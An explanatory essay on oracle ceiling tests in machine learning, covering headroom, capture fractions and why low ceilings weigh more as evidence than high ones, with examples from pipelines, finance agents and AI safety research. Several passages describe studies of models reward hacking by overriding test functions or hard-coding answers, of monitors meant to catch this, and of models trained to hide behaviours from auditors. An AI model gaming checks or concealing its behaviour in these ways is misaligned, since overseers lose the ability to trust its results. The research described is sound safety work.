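# Oracle ceilings as evidence: what low and high ceilings show about a research direction

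## What an oracle ceiling is and how it is measured

An oracle ceiling test measures how much a system would improve if one of its parts worked perfectly. A team can spend years improving one part of a complex system, and the result may make little difference to the whole. The test lets the team estimate the possible gain before starting. They replace the part's output with correct answers supplied by hand, run the rest of the system as usual, and measure how much the final result improves.

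Machine-learning engineers use the method to decide which part of a product to work on next. AI safety researchers also use it, for instance to find out how much a perfect cheating detector would improve a language model's training. The result matters for funding because there is little point in building an imperfect part if even a perfect one would help very little. If a perfect part would help a great deal, the test still does not show that anyone can build a real one that comes close.

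### The quantities involved

A research direction, in this context, is a line of work that aims to improve one component of a system or to supply the system with one kind of information. The baseline, *B*, is the result the system reaches without that improvement. An oracle is a stand-in for the component that has access to the true answer. Nobody could deploy it, because in real use the true answer is exactly what is missing. The oracle ceiling, *C*, is the result the system reaches with the oracle in the component's place, and the headroom, *H*, is the distance between the two results:

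*H* = *C* − *B*

A feasible method uses only the information and resources available in real use. If such a method brings the system to a result *F*, its capture fraction is the share of the headroom that it gains:

capture fraction = (*F* − *B*) / (*C* − *B*)

The capture fraction is 1 when the real method does as well as the oracle, 0 when it adds nothing to the baseline, and negative when it makes the system worse. When the headroom is close to zero, the fraction is useless because dividing by a tiny number magnifies measurement noise. When lower scores are better, as with an error rate, the headroom is *B* − *C*, but the formula for the capture fraction stays the same.

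### Running the test

The first step in measuring an oracle ceiling is to choose a metric. In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for running machine-learning projects, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2018) advises teams to use a single number, because with two, one can improve while the other gets worse. Where two things matter, Ng suggests setting a minimum standard for one and optimizing the other, for example by choosing the most accurate classifier among those that answer within 100 milliseconds. A test of a cheating detector needs a similar decision, because the detector could reduce cheating but make the model worse at its task.

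After choosing a metric, the team scores the baseline system on a set of test examples. It then replaces one component's output with ground truth (the verified correct answers), leaves the other components unchanged, and reruns the system on the same examples. It subtracts the baseline score from the new score. Both scores measure the system's final output, not the component's accuracy on its own task.

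Ng works through the test in the lecture slides *Application example*, using a system that reads text in photographs. The system is a pipeline, in which each component works on the output of the one before. Text detection finds the regions of the image that contain writing, character segmentation cuts those regions into single characters, and character recognition identifies each character. The metric is the share of characters that the system reads correctly, and the values given for it are illustrative.

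| Components with hand-supplied correct output | Accuracy of the whole system | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 72% | – |
| Text detection | 89% | 17 points |
| Text detection and character segmentation | 90% | 1 point |
| All three | 100% | 10 points |

Perfect text detection would add 17 points, so a team has good reason to consider working on it. If a real improvement to the text detector raised the system from 72% to 80%, its capture fraction would be 8/17, or about 0.47. Segmentation looks like a poor choice to work on, since even a perfect segmenter would add only one point.

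The gains in the table are cumulative, however, because each row keeps the earlier components perfect. The 1 point for segmentation is therefore the gain from perfecting it once text detection makes no mistakes. The table does not show how much perfect segmentation would add to the 72% baseline with the existing text detector. Ng acknowledges in *Machine Learning Yearning* that the results can shift slightly if two components swap places in the order, but still considers the analysis good guidance. The last row necessarily reaches 100%, because the correct output of the final component is the correct answer.

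A second example on the same slides, also invented, concerns a face recognition system with a baseline of 85%. Perfect background removal raises that to 85.1%, and adding perfect face detection raises it to 91%. *18_application-example-photo-ocr note18* (2018), a transcript of the lecture, includes a story that Ng presents as true with the details obscured. Two engineers on a computer-vision project spent about 18 months improving background removal. They devised complicated algorithms and published a research paper, then found that the work made no great difference to their application. They might have learned this at the outset from a ceiling test, but only with enough examples, since Ng notes in the handbook that a test set of 100 cannot reveal a difference of 0.1 points.

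A team can also apply the same replacement to one mistake at a time. Ng's handbook describes a system that first finds a cat in a picture and then decides whether it is a Siamese. For each wrong answer, the team draws the correct box around the cat by hand and runs the breed classifier again. They attribute the mistake to the cat detector if the answer is now right, and to the classifier if it is still wrong. The counts estimate how much of the total error each component causes.

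Ng's *Advice for applying Machine Learning* distinguishes ceiling tests from ablation, in which engineers remove components to see how much worse the system gets. Ablation explains the difference between a poorer system and the current one, such as how a set of added features raised a spam filter's accuracy from 94% to 99.9% in Ng's example. A ceiling test explains the difference between the current system and a perfect one, so only the ceiling test bears directly on what future work could gain.

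### Three kinds of oracle

Like Ng, Alzahrani (2026) replaces components with oracles in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, which tests an automated agent that allocates an investment portfolio. The agent infers whether the market is in a boom, a stagnation or a crisis, then generates scenarios of future returns. Alzahrani swaps one component at a time for a perfect counterpart and reruns the agent. The oracles are subject to the same trading limits and costs as the agent, since ignoring them would inflate the headroom. The experiment uses a simulated market because historical records don't show which condition the market was truly in. The method always requires knowing the truth, at least for the test examples.

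A selection oracle works differently. The system produces several outputs for the same input, and the oracle looks at the answer key afterwards and keeps the best one. If *c*ᵢₖ is 1 when output *k* for question *i* is correct and 0 when it is wrong, the ceiling over *N* questions is

*C* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxₖ *c*ᵢₖ

In *FINEXAM-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) computed such a ceiling for language models on questions from professional finance exams. The models answered each question both directly and with financial formulas retrieved by search. Choosing the right version every time would have added 7.25 or 7.46 points, depending on the set-up. For real use, the team trained a small classifier to decide, from the question and the direct answer, when to switch to the retrieved formulas. It raised accuracy on 5,088 held-out questions from 70.83% to 71.23%, a capture fraction of about 5% against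 either ceiling. This fraction is rough because the classifier's gain was measured only on the held-out questions.

Capture fractions vary. *Amplitude-Only FFN Intervention for Tool-Structured LLM Inference* (2026) tests ways of adjusting signal strength inside language models. For one model, the headroom was 11.99 points and a learned selector gained 4.27, a capture fraction of 0.36, although the paper does not present that selector as ready for deployment. For another model, the headroom was 6.87 points, but the setting that did best on the training data lost 0.11 points on the test, so the fraction was slightly below zero.

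A selection oracle's ceiling rises with the number of outputs even when the outputs are guesses. Ten coin flips, for example, have a 99.9% chance of including at least one right answer to a yes-or-no question. *Oracle headroom without signal* (2026), a paper on estimating heart rate from thermal images, derives the equivalent for numerical estimates. If *K* candidate estimates are independent, spread evenly over the possible range and unrelated to the true heart rate, the error of the oracle's pick still shrinks in proportion to 1/*K*. Part of a selection oracle's headroom may therefore be luck that no real selector could reproduce.

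The remaining kind of oracle supplies perfect labels to a training process, and AI safety researchers use it to study reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a numerical reward for each answer and is updated to earn more. Reward hacking means earning that reward without doing the intended task. In *Steering RL Training*, for example, a small language model earns reward for solving programming problems, and a function called run_tests() checks its solutions. A loophole lets the model write its own version of run_tests() that passes any code.

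A monitor is a classifier, probe or model that flags unwanted behaviour in an AI system so that the training process can penalise or discard the offending answers. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses two realistic types. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The other is a second language model that scores each answer for signs of hacking. The oracle is a monitor with ground-truth labels for which answers are hacks, which it gets by running the full set of correct tests.

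Here the oracle supplies the truth during training, which changes what the model learns. Researchers measure the finished model without the oracle. The baseline is a model trained with the loophole open and no monitor. Each comparison needs new training runs. Runs differ by chance, so Wong and colleagues repeated each one ten times with different random seeds.

A perfect monitor gives the ceiling but doesn't show how good a real monitor has to be. To estimate that, researchers use a degraded oracle, which is an oracle with errors added on purpose. *Steering RL Training* flips some of the true labels at random to simulate monitors that are right 90% or 70% of the time, and Wong and colleagues add a monitor that is right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Plotting the system's result against the oracle's accuracy shows roughly where the benefit fades. The same technique can be used on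 other components. For example, an engineer could shift the hand-drawn boxes in Ng's text-recognition pipeline by a few pixels and rerun it. Random errors are a simplification, since real components' mistakes usually follow a pattern.

Perfect labels also provide a reference for proxy methods, which train on or measure a substitute because the true target is unavailable. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models, which score other models' answers. Its proxy methods train a strong reward model on labels from a weaker source instead of reliable "gold" labels. The ceiling comes from the same kind of model trained directly on gold labels from the test domain. On unfamiliar domains, the best proxy method fell 5.45 points short of that ceiling on average.

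### What the ceiling is a ceiling on

An oracle ceiling describes one component, in one system, on one metric. The 89% in Ng's table is the result of combining perfect text detection with a particular segmenter and recogniser. A better recogniser would raise it, so it is not a limit on how well machines can read text. A ceiling test cannot support broader claims about the limits of a model's capabilities.

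A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Saturation is a property of the benchmark and is different from an oracle ceiling, but it interferes with ceiling tests because headroom can never exceed the distance from the baseline to the maximum score. If the baseline is already 98%, no component can show more than 2 points of headroom, however much it would help on harder examples. Wong and colleagues therefore ask that a model's performance in a good test environment not start out saturated.

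Terminology for oracle ceilings varies. Ng uses the term "ceiling analysis" and describes its result as an upper bound. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) uses "oracle upper bounds", including a "hindsight oracle" that keeps the best score a model reached at any point in its training. "Skyline" is another common name for a reference result that depends on unavailable information. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) measures "selectable headroom" with a selection oracle, and *Expanding LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls such a gap an oracle target to distinguish it from what a feasible selector gains. Health economists use "headroom" for a related calculation about medical products. Decision theorists use the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the expected gain from deciding with all uncertainty removed.

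Sometimes the same terms refer to different quantities. In *CueRator* (2026), on video analysis, the "oracle ceiling" is the average score of a formula when its parameters are tuned separately for each video. The settings are chosen with hindsight, but no component is made perfect. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), on probes that read information out of AI models, defines headroom as the ceiling minus a "floor", which serves as the baseline. In one of its validation experiments, the ceiling for the same target is 0.822 on familiar data and 0.466 on a new kind of data. A probe that scored 0.45 would be close to the ceiling on the new data but only a little over half the ceiling on the familiar data.

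## Why low and high ceilings differ in evidential weight

A low oracle ceiling can count against every method in a research direction, including methods nobody has invented yet. A high ceiling is usually much weaker evidence for the direction, because it leaves open whether any real method can come close to the oracle.

Here, a ceiling is low if the headroom is smaller than the minimum worthwhile effect, the smallest improvement that would justify the cost of the research. Otherwise, it is high. A ceiling with 2 points of headroom could therefore be low for an expensive project and high for a cheap one.

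### The argument from a low ceiling

The case for dropping a direction after a low ceiling has three premises:

1. No feasible method in the direction can beat the oracle.
2. The test measured the oracle's true headroom in the setting that matters.
3. That headroom is below the minimum worthwhile effect.

Therefore, no feasible method in the direction is worthwhile.

The argument is valid, which means that the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. Let δ be the minimum worthwhile effect. By premise 1, a feasible method's result *F* is at most the ceiling *C*, so the method's gain over the baseline *B* is at most the headroom. By premises 2 and 3, the headroom is less than δ. It follows that

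*F* − *B* ≤ *C* − *B* < δ

The derivation uses no facts about how the method works, so it covers methods that don't exist yet. In Ng's invented face recognition system, for example, perfect background removal added 0.1 points. If premises 1 and 2 held, a team that needed at least 1 point could drop background removal without comparing algorithms.

Premise 1 is false if a real method can help in a way the oracle does not. This cannot happen with a selection oracle, because no selector can do better than one that always picks the best output, but for other oracles premise 1 is an assumption about the system. Premise 2 is false if, for instance, a later component cannot use the improvement the oracle supplies.

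The conclusion can be false only if at least one of the three premises is false, so its chance of being false is at most the sum of theirs. If each premise has a 5% chance of being false, that sum is 15%.

### Why the reverse argument fails

If the headroom is large, a parallel argument would keep premises 1 and 2, change premise 3 to "that headroom is at least the minimum worthwhile effect", and conclude that some feasible method is worthwhile. This argument is invalid, and the earlier example of answering yes-or-no questions with ten coin flips is a counterexample. The baseline is 50%, so the selection oracle's headroom is almost 50 points. All the premises are true, but a selector without the answer key has no information about which flips are correct, so no feasible method can be expected to score above 50%.

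Premise 1 puts an upper limit on *F*, and a large headroom raises that limit, but neither puts a lower limit on *F*. The conclusion also requires that some feasible method have a capture fraction of at least δ/*H*, where δ is the minimum worthwhile effect and *H* is the headroom. Perfect text detection added 17 points in Ng's pipeline. If the minimum worthwhile effect were 3 points, a real text detector would need to capture about 18% of that headroom. If the headroom were only 4 points, it would need to capture 75%. A higher ceiling therefore makes this requirement easier to meet, but we still need evidence that a method can meet it. The classifier that Lin and colleagues trained on finance questions captured only about 5% of its headroom, less than either target.

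A low ceiling implies that there is no worthwhile method to find. Even if a high ceiling did guarantee that one existed, researchers might never find it.

### The asymmetry in probabilities

Since nobody can be certain of premises 1 and 2, a low ceiling makes success improbable, not impossible. A likelihood ratio measures how much a test result should change the estimated odds of success. It is the probability of the result if the direction will succeed, divided by its probability if the direction will fail. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means the result is uninformative.

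Consider an invented example. A funder thinks that a direction has a 0.20 chance of success. Among directions that will succeed, 98% have a high measured ceiling. The other 2% are cases in which premise 1 or 2 fails and the test wrongly comes out low. Among directions that will fail, 70% also have a high ceiling, because there is room for improvement that nobody manages to use. Out of 1,000 such directions, the expected numbers are:

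| | High ceiling | Low ceiling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will succeed | 196 | 4 | 200 |
| Will fail | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| Total | 756 | 244 | 1,000 |

Of the 756 directions with a high ceiling, 196 will succeed, so a high ceiling raises the chance of success from 0.20 to about 0.26. Of the 244 with a low ceiling, only 4 will succeed, so a low ceiling reduces the chance to about 0.016. The likelihood ratio is 0.98/0.70, or 1.4, for a high ceiling and 0.02/0.30, or 1/15, for a low one.

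How much a funder can rely on a low ceiling depends heavily on the 2% figure, the rate at which the test wrongly comes out low for directions that will succeed. If that rate were 10%, the ratio for a low ceiling would weaken from 1/15 to 1/3. The chance of success after a low ceiling would then be about 0.077, nearly five times as high as with the 2% rate.

### Why a high ceiling must count for something

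It is tempting to conclude that a low ceiling is bad news and a high one is no news at all. Probability theory rules this out. Before the test, the chance of success must equal the average of the chances after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is:

P(success) = P(success | high) × P(high) + P(success | low) × P(low)

In the example, the funder's estimates after a high and a low result, weighted by the probability of each result, average to the starting estimate: 0.259 × 0.756 + 0.016 × 0.244 ≈ 0.20. Because the average must equal the starting estimate, if a low result would lower the estimate, a high result must raise it.

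Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* derives and names this rule, which statisticians know as the law of total expectation. Yudkowsky illustrates a violation with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, in which accusers treated both a wicked life and a virtuous one as proof of guilt. A research team makes the same mistake if it treats a high ceiling as support for its project and explains away a low one.

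The rule also means that a likely result that shifts the estimate a little must balance an unlikely result that shifts it a lot in the other direction. Here the high ceiling has a 76% chance and adds about 6 percentage points, while the low ceiling has a 24% chance and subtracts about 18, so nobody can expect a ceiling test to make a direction look better on average. A team that is already confident of finding headroom should expect to learn little from finding it.

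### How much a high ceiling counts

The weight of a high ceiling as evidence depends on how common high ceilings are among directions that will fail. If 10% of those directions had high ceilings instead of 70%, finding a high ceiling would raise the chance of success from 0.20 to about 0.71. The next table varies this share and keeps the other numbers in the example fixed.

| Share of failing directions with a high ceiling | Likelihood ratio of a high ceiling | Chance of success after a high ceiling | Likelihood ratio of a low ceiling | Chance of success after a low ceiling |
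|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.21 | 1/5 | 0.048 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.26 | 1/15 | 0.016 |
| 40% | 2.5 | 0.38 | 1/30 | 0.008 |
| 10% | 9.8 | 0.71 | 1/45 | 0.006 |
| 2% | 49 | 0.92 | 1/49 | 0.005 |

The size of the asymmetry therefore depends on the error rates. Measured by likelihood ratios, a low ceiling is stronger evidence than a high one as long as failing directions have high ceilings more often than successful directions have low ones. In the bottom row, both error rates are 2%, so the two results are equally strong. A high ceiling can still look stronger when the change is measured in percentage points. In the 10% row, a high ceiling raises the estimate by 51 points and a low one lowers it by only 19, because an estimate that starts at 20% can't fall by more than 20 points.

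Funders rarely know what share of failing directions have high ceilings, but they may be able to estimate how often similar ceiling tests come out high overall. The chance of success after a high ceiling cannot exceed the prior chance divided by that frequency. If three-quarters of comparable tests come out high, a prior of 0.20 can rise to at most 0.27. If only a quarter do, it could rise as far as 0.80. Funders can calculate this limit without knowing how the earlier directions turned out. Published tests may be a poor sample, however, because teams have more reason to write up a large headroom than a small one.

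Red-team evaluations, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers from an AI model, depend on base rates in a similar way. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the hypothesis that a model gives harmful answers at some elevated rate with the hypothesis that it gives them at half that rate. The test uses 520 prompts, treated as independent.

If the elevated rate is 1 in 100, a clean sheet with no harmful answers cuts the odds of the elevated rate by a factor of about 14. It is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer, which at this rate also favours the safer hypothesis, because the elevated rate would lead testers to expect about five. If the elevated rate is 1 in 10,000, a clean sheet shifts the odds by less than 3%, while one harmful answer nearly doubles them. So a clean sheet is strong evidence for some harms and almost worthless for others.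 (Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the most that a single result can shift the odds, which is a different quantity from an oracle ceiling.)

Kaur also warns against reporting how often a test catches unsafe models without reporting how often it flags safe ones. In one of the paper's examples, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. Five failed campaigns of this kind provide less evidence of safety than one failed campaign that would have succeeded against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Likewise, we learn little from the fact that 98% of successful directions have high ceilings unless we also know what percentage of unsuccessful directions do.

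### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Political scientists have names for tests in which passing and failing carry different weight. In process tracing, a researcher tests explanations of a single case, such as a revolution, by looking for specific evidence within it. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) builds on Stephen Van Evera's categories, sorting the tests by whether passing is necessary or sufficient for accepting a hypothesis. A hypothesis must pass a hoop test to stay in contention, but passing does not confirm it. Passing a smoking gun test confirms a hypothesis, while failing only weakens it somewhat.

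An oracle ceiling test is a hoop test for the hypothesis that a research direction will succeed. A direction must show enough headroom to remain worth considering, but many directions that will fail can also do so.

Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that passing a hoop test supports a hypothesis more when the required condition is rare. His example is Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen's claim that women have relatively high status in the Indian state of Kerala but not in most of India. If the claim is right, women in Kerala should have relatively high rates of literacy and survival, and they do. Few Indian states, or other very poor places, meet that condition, so passing is substantial evidence for the claim. If the condition were present everywhere, every hypothesis would pass and the test would be trivial.

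The rarity of the condition matters in the same way as the share of failing directions with high ceilings in the table above. A selection oracle that chooses among enough outputs is a hoop test that is almost trivial to pass, because it finds headroom even when the outputs are coin flips. A component oracle is a harder test in a pipeline where perfecting most components barely changes the final result.

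*Process Tracing with Bayes* (Bennett, 2014) gives a numerical example of a smoking gun test. The hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.40. The evidence would turn up 20% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Finding the evidence raises the probability to 0.73, while failing to find it lowers the probability only to 0.36. With the ceiling test, by contrast, a pass raises the probability slightly and a failure lowers it steeply.

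A working prototype is the natural smoking gun for a research direction. Early prototypes often fail even when the direction is sound, so one failure is weak evidence against it, but unsound directions rarely produce a prototype that works. If a successful prototype had Bennett's likelihood ratio of 4, it would raise the estimate after a high ceiling from 0.26 to about 0.58. Four more high ceilings, each with a ratio of 1.4, would move the estimate about as far, but only if they were independent of one another, which repeated ceiling tests on the same system rarely are. Bennett points out that a piece of evidence adds nothing if an earlier piece already determines it.

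Bennett also retracts his earlier use of "necessary" and "sufficient" for these tests as too categorical, because no evidence can make a hypothesis completely certain or impossible. Collier similarly treats the categories as a useful guide that researchers should not apply rigidly. The same caution applies to ceilings. In the example, 4 directions succeed despite a low ceiling, although failing a strict hoop test would have ruled them out.

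### Popper's asymmetry

Karl Popper made a different asymmetry central to the philosophy of science. A single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of white swans can prove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that claims of existence work the other way round. One unicorn would prove that unicorns exist, but no search can prove that they don't, since there might be one somewhere else.

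The claim that a direction contains a worthwhile method is an existence claim. One working method would prove it, but ten failed methods don't refute it, because the eleventh might work. A low ceiling can refute it only with the help of premise 1, which is a general claim about every feasible method. On Popper's account, observations can refute a general claim but never prove it. So unless premise 1 is true by construction, as it is for a selection oracle, the refutation of the direction depends on a generalization that could turn out to be false.

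### Which assumption a low ceiling refutes

The physicist Pierre Duhem raised a broader problem for refutations, which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended to all knowledge. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, scientists also need auxiliary assumptions, for example about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but in Duhem's words "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed."

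The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates the problem with two planets. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist, and the orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

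For a ceiling test, the group consists of premises 1 and 2 and the hypothesis that the direction contains a worthwhile method. Together they imply that the measured headroom will be at least the minimum worthwhile effect. If it is lower, either the direction contains no worthwhile method or at least one of the premises is false.

Probabilities can show whether a low ceiling counts more against the direction or against the premises. Suppose premise 1 or 2 has a 5% chance of failing, regardless of the direction's merits. If a premise fails for a direction that will succeed, the ceiling is low 40% of the time, which gives the 2% used earlier. Directions that will fail have low ceilings 30% of the time, whether or not the premises hold. If the prior chance of success is 0.20, a low ceiling cuts it to 0.016 but raises the chance that a premise failed only from 5% to about 7%. In this example,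 a low ceiling therefore counts almost entirely against the direction.

Now suppose the direction already had strong support, with a prior of 0.90. The same low ceiling lowers its chance of success to 0.375 and raises the chance that a premise failed from 5% to about 41%. Astronomers were in a similar position with Uranus when they had good reason to trust Newton's theory and looked for the error elsewhere. A team with strong independent evidence for a direction may therefore be right to question a low ceiling before abandoning the work.

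Philosophers disagree about whether such calculations solve Duhem's problem. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against those who think there is no solution, and offers a different Bayesian one. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that the Bayesian approach does not settle which hypothesis is to blame, and that scientists often solve the problem by testing the auxiliary assumptions separately. Her objection matters in practice for ceiling tests, because the calculation above divides the blame using numbers that two funders could reasonably dispute, whereas a separate check of the test could give both new evidence.

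Popper accepted that scientists may save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, but only if the change leads to new predictions that could fail. The hypothesis of an eighth planet met this standard because it predicted where astronomers would find the planet. A team with a low ceiling can follow the same rule. If it believes the test examples were too easy, it can predict that headroom will appear on harder ones, choose those examples in advance and run the oracle again. But if it claims only that the direction will be useful in some other, unnamed setting, no result could count against the claim.

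## When a ceiling near zero comes from the test, not the direction

A low ceiling counts against a research direction only if premise 2 holds, meaning that the test measured the oracle's true headroom in the setting that matters. The premise can fail even when a team runs the test correctly. The system may have no useful way to respond to the oracle's information, or a later component may fail to use it. The problem the direction addresses may rarely occur in the test, or the team may have too few runs to distinguish zero headroom from a worthwhile amount.

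### Information that the system cannot act on

Suppose a coding agent completes 90% of its tasks correctly and leaves a hidden fault in the other 10%. The metric is the share of tasks completed without a fault, and a perfect monitor catches every fault. If the system can only respond by cancelling the task, the score stays at 90% and the headroom is zero. If it can restart the task, and the second attempt is as reliable as the first, the score rises to 99%. The monitor is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the action set, the responses available to the system.

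Alzahrani expresses this by writing the ceiling as a function of both information and actions:

*J*\*(*I*, *A*) = sup { *J*(π) : π ∈ Π(*I*, *A*) }

Here *I* is the available information, *A* is the action set and *J* is the metric. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and Π(*I*, *A*) is the set of all policies that use only that information and those actions. The "sup" (supremum) is the best result these policies can reach or approach. Adding actions or information can never lower *J*\*, because every old policy is still available. A low ceiling with one action set therefore cannot show that the information has little value, since a wider set might raise the ceiling.

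In Alzahrani's portfolio experiment, every oracle is given the true market state (boom, stagnation or crisis), but the oracles differ in how they may use it. The metric is the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the volatility of returns. The table's last column compares each oracle with a fixed mix of two standard portfolios. The mix had the same maximum drawdown, or largest fall from a peak, as the oracle.

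| What the policy may do | Sharpe ratio | Advantage over a fixed mix with equal drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the best fixed mix of two standard portfolios, ignoring market conditions | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Switch between the two portfolios | 0.84 | +0.18 |
| Hold a different portfolio in each condition | 1.06 | +0.38 |
| Follow the best sequence of portfolios, chosen in hindsight | 1.28 | +0.62 |

Over 24 paired runs, the oracle that could only switch between two portfolios beat the best fixed mix by 0.07 ± 0.08 (the rounded ratios differ by 0.06). The interval includes zero, so a team that stopped there might have decided that knowing the market's condition was useless. An oracle with the same information but a separate portfolio for each condition beat the fixed mix by 0.28 ± 0.08. The choice of metric also mattered, because the switching oracle took more risk than the best fixed mix. At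 equal drawdown, its advantage was 0.18.

The baseline could only mix two portfolios, so part of the 0.28 may come from the freedom to choose other portfolios rather than from knowing the market's condition. A cleaner test would give the uninformed baseline the same freedom. Another of Alzahrani's results suggests that the information matters. One version of the system planned its portfolio by resampling past returns and had a Sharpe ratio of 0.44. When it resampled only returns from the matching market condition, with the same trading rules, the ratio was 0.85, though each version was run only five times.

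An action set can also be too narrow by accident. Alzahrani's original settings capped the weight on expected returns at 2, which was so low that the risk term dominated. The agent therefore minimised risk and never changed its portfolio to suit the market. With those settings, even perfect knowledge of the market's condition would have looked useless. Alzahrani noticed the problem and raised the cap to 30 before looking at the results.

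The remedy is to hold the information fixed, widen the action set for both the oracle and the baseline, and measure again. The team also needs a policy that uses the wider set well, because the formula describes the best possible policy and a real system can do worse with more actions available. When Alzahrani removed a limit on trading, the agent's Sharpe ratio fell from 0.465 to 0.377.

These numbers are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in AI safety, because a single author built the agent and ran the audit, the market is synthetic, and the agent contains no language model. But the mathematical point is general, and the experiment shows that a narrow action set can hide most of the measured headroom.

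### Improvements that another component hides

Masking occurs when a later component fails to use an improvement in an earlier one. In Alzahrani's agent, a detector of market conditions feeds a scenario generator, which feeds an allocator that chooses the portfolio. The detector is poor, and the share of crisis days it recognises falls from 54% to 7% as extreme returns become more common. Yet giving the generator the true market condition changed the Sharpe ratio by only +0.041 ± 0.153 over 16 paired runs.

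The generator was discarding most of the information it received, so the ceiling near zero doesn't show that better detection has no value. Even when given the true condition, the generator reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between a boom and a crisis. When Alzahrani bypassed it and gave the allocator past returns from the matching condition, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.465 to 1.141 across ten paired runs.

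Alzahrani also checked whether the allocator was ignoring its input. Replacing boom scenarios with crisis scenarios shifted the allocator's portfolio slightly more than it would have shifted a perfectly informed policy's portfolio, and in a broadly similar direction. The allocator would therefore have used a correct signal if it had received one. Any team can run this check by drastically changing a component's input and seeing whether its output changes. If the output doesn't change, a null result for an earlier component doesn't show how much that earlier component could help.

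Alzahrani concludes that if replacing a component with a perfect one improves the result, the component is a bottleneck. If the result doesn't improve, the component's importance is "unresolved", because something later may be masking it. This looks like the reverse of the asymmetry between high and low ceilings, where the low one is decisive.

The two rules are compatible because they apply to different questions. Alzahrani asks where a system loses value, which the gain from a perfect component shows directly. A funder asks whether research on the component will succeed, which also depends on whether any real method can achieve that gain. A null result can rule out a benefit from fixing that component alone in that system, but not from fixing it together with the component that masks it or using it in a different system. A company that plans to replace only its detector can therefore rely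 on a precise null result. A funder of research for future systems needs to know whether the other components will stay the same.

Even the narrow conclusion requires a precise estimate. The interval for the gain from perfect detection runs from about −0.11 to +0.19, which rules out a gain of 0.3 from better detection alone but not a gain of 0.1.

A factorial experiment can reveal bottlenecks that disappear only when several components are repaired together. It tests every combination of real and perfect components, which takes 2ᵏ set-ups for *k* components. Alzahrani ran one on the three outputs that the generator passes to the allocator: average returns, covariances (how returns move together) and the scenarios themselves. The table shows five of the seven repairs. The other two each added covariances to a single repair, which made almost no difference.

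| Generator outputs replaced with accurate ones | Change in Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Covariances | −0.001 ± 0.001 |
| Average returns | +0.020 ± 0.206 |
| Scenarios | +0.079 ± 0.066 |
| Average returns and scenarios | +0.221 ± 0.160 |
| All three | +0.218 ± 0.164 |

Replacing average returns and scenarios together gained more than twice the sum of the gains from replacing each alone. This suggests that each replacement makes the other more useful, but with six paired runs the interval for the extra gain is 0.120 ± 0.184, which includes zero. Alzahrani therefore treats the joint improvement as supported and the interaction as unresolved. The study did not test every combination of real or perfect detectors with real or bypassed generators, a test that would settle the value of detection.

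Even if masking explains a low ceiling, the direction may still be a poor investment. If a better detector helps only alongside a better generator, both projects have to succeed. If each has an independent 30% chance, the chance that both succeed is 9%, and the funder has to pay for both.

Masking also affects tests of language models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An investigator agent, itself a language model, then tried to identify each behaviour through ordinary chat and succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

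One extra tool let the investigator write the start of a text for the model to continue outside the chat format, which can reveal what the model conceals in conversation. The tool did not improve the success rate, and the investigator never used it in two-thirds of the runs. When another model wrote varied openings and passed the results to the investigator, success rose to 58.0%. Both versions used the same technique, so a team that tested only the first would have underestimated it.

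The investigator also failed to use good evidence. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. A tool for reading the models' internal activations pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. None of these tools is an oracle, so 58.0% is not a ceiling. But the same failure could lower a measured ceiling if a weak investigator received perfect evidence and could not use it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable.

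Perfect input can even make a system perform worse. Engineers often train a later component on the flawed output of an earlier one, so correct output differs from what it was trained on. *Fixes That Fail* (2021) calls such cases "self-defeating improvements". In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), simulating a fix to one component of an image-captioning system produced a caption with more errors. Before accepting a low or negative headroom, a team can retrain the later components on the oracle's output and run the test again.

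### Problems that rarely occur in the test

A monitor can only prevent misbehaviour that would otherwise happen. If a model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks, a perfect monitor can reduce that rate by at most 0.1 percentage points. If a later model misbehaves in 5% of tasks, which might happen, a perfect monitor could reduce the rate by up to 5 points. The first ceiling is correct for the first model, but it doesn't limit how much monitoring could help the second.

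The headroom is the product of two quantities:

*H* = *p* × *d*

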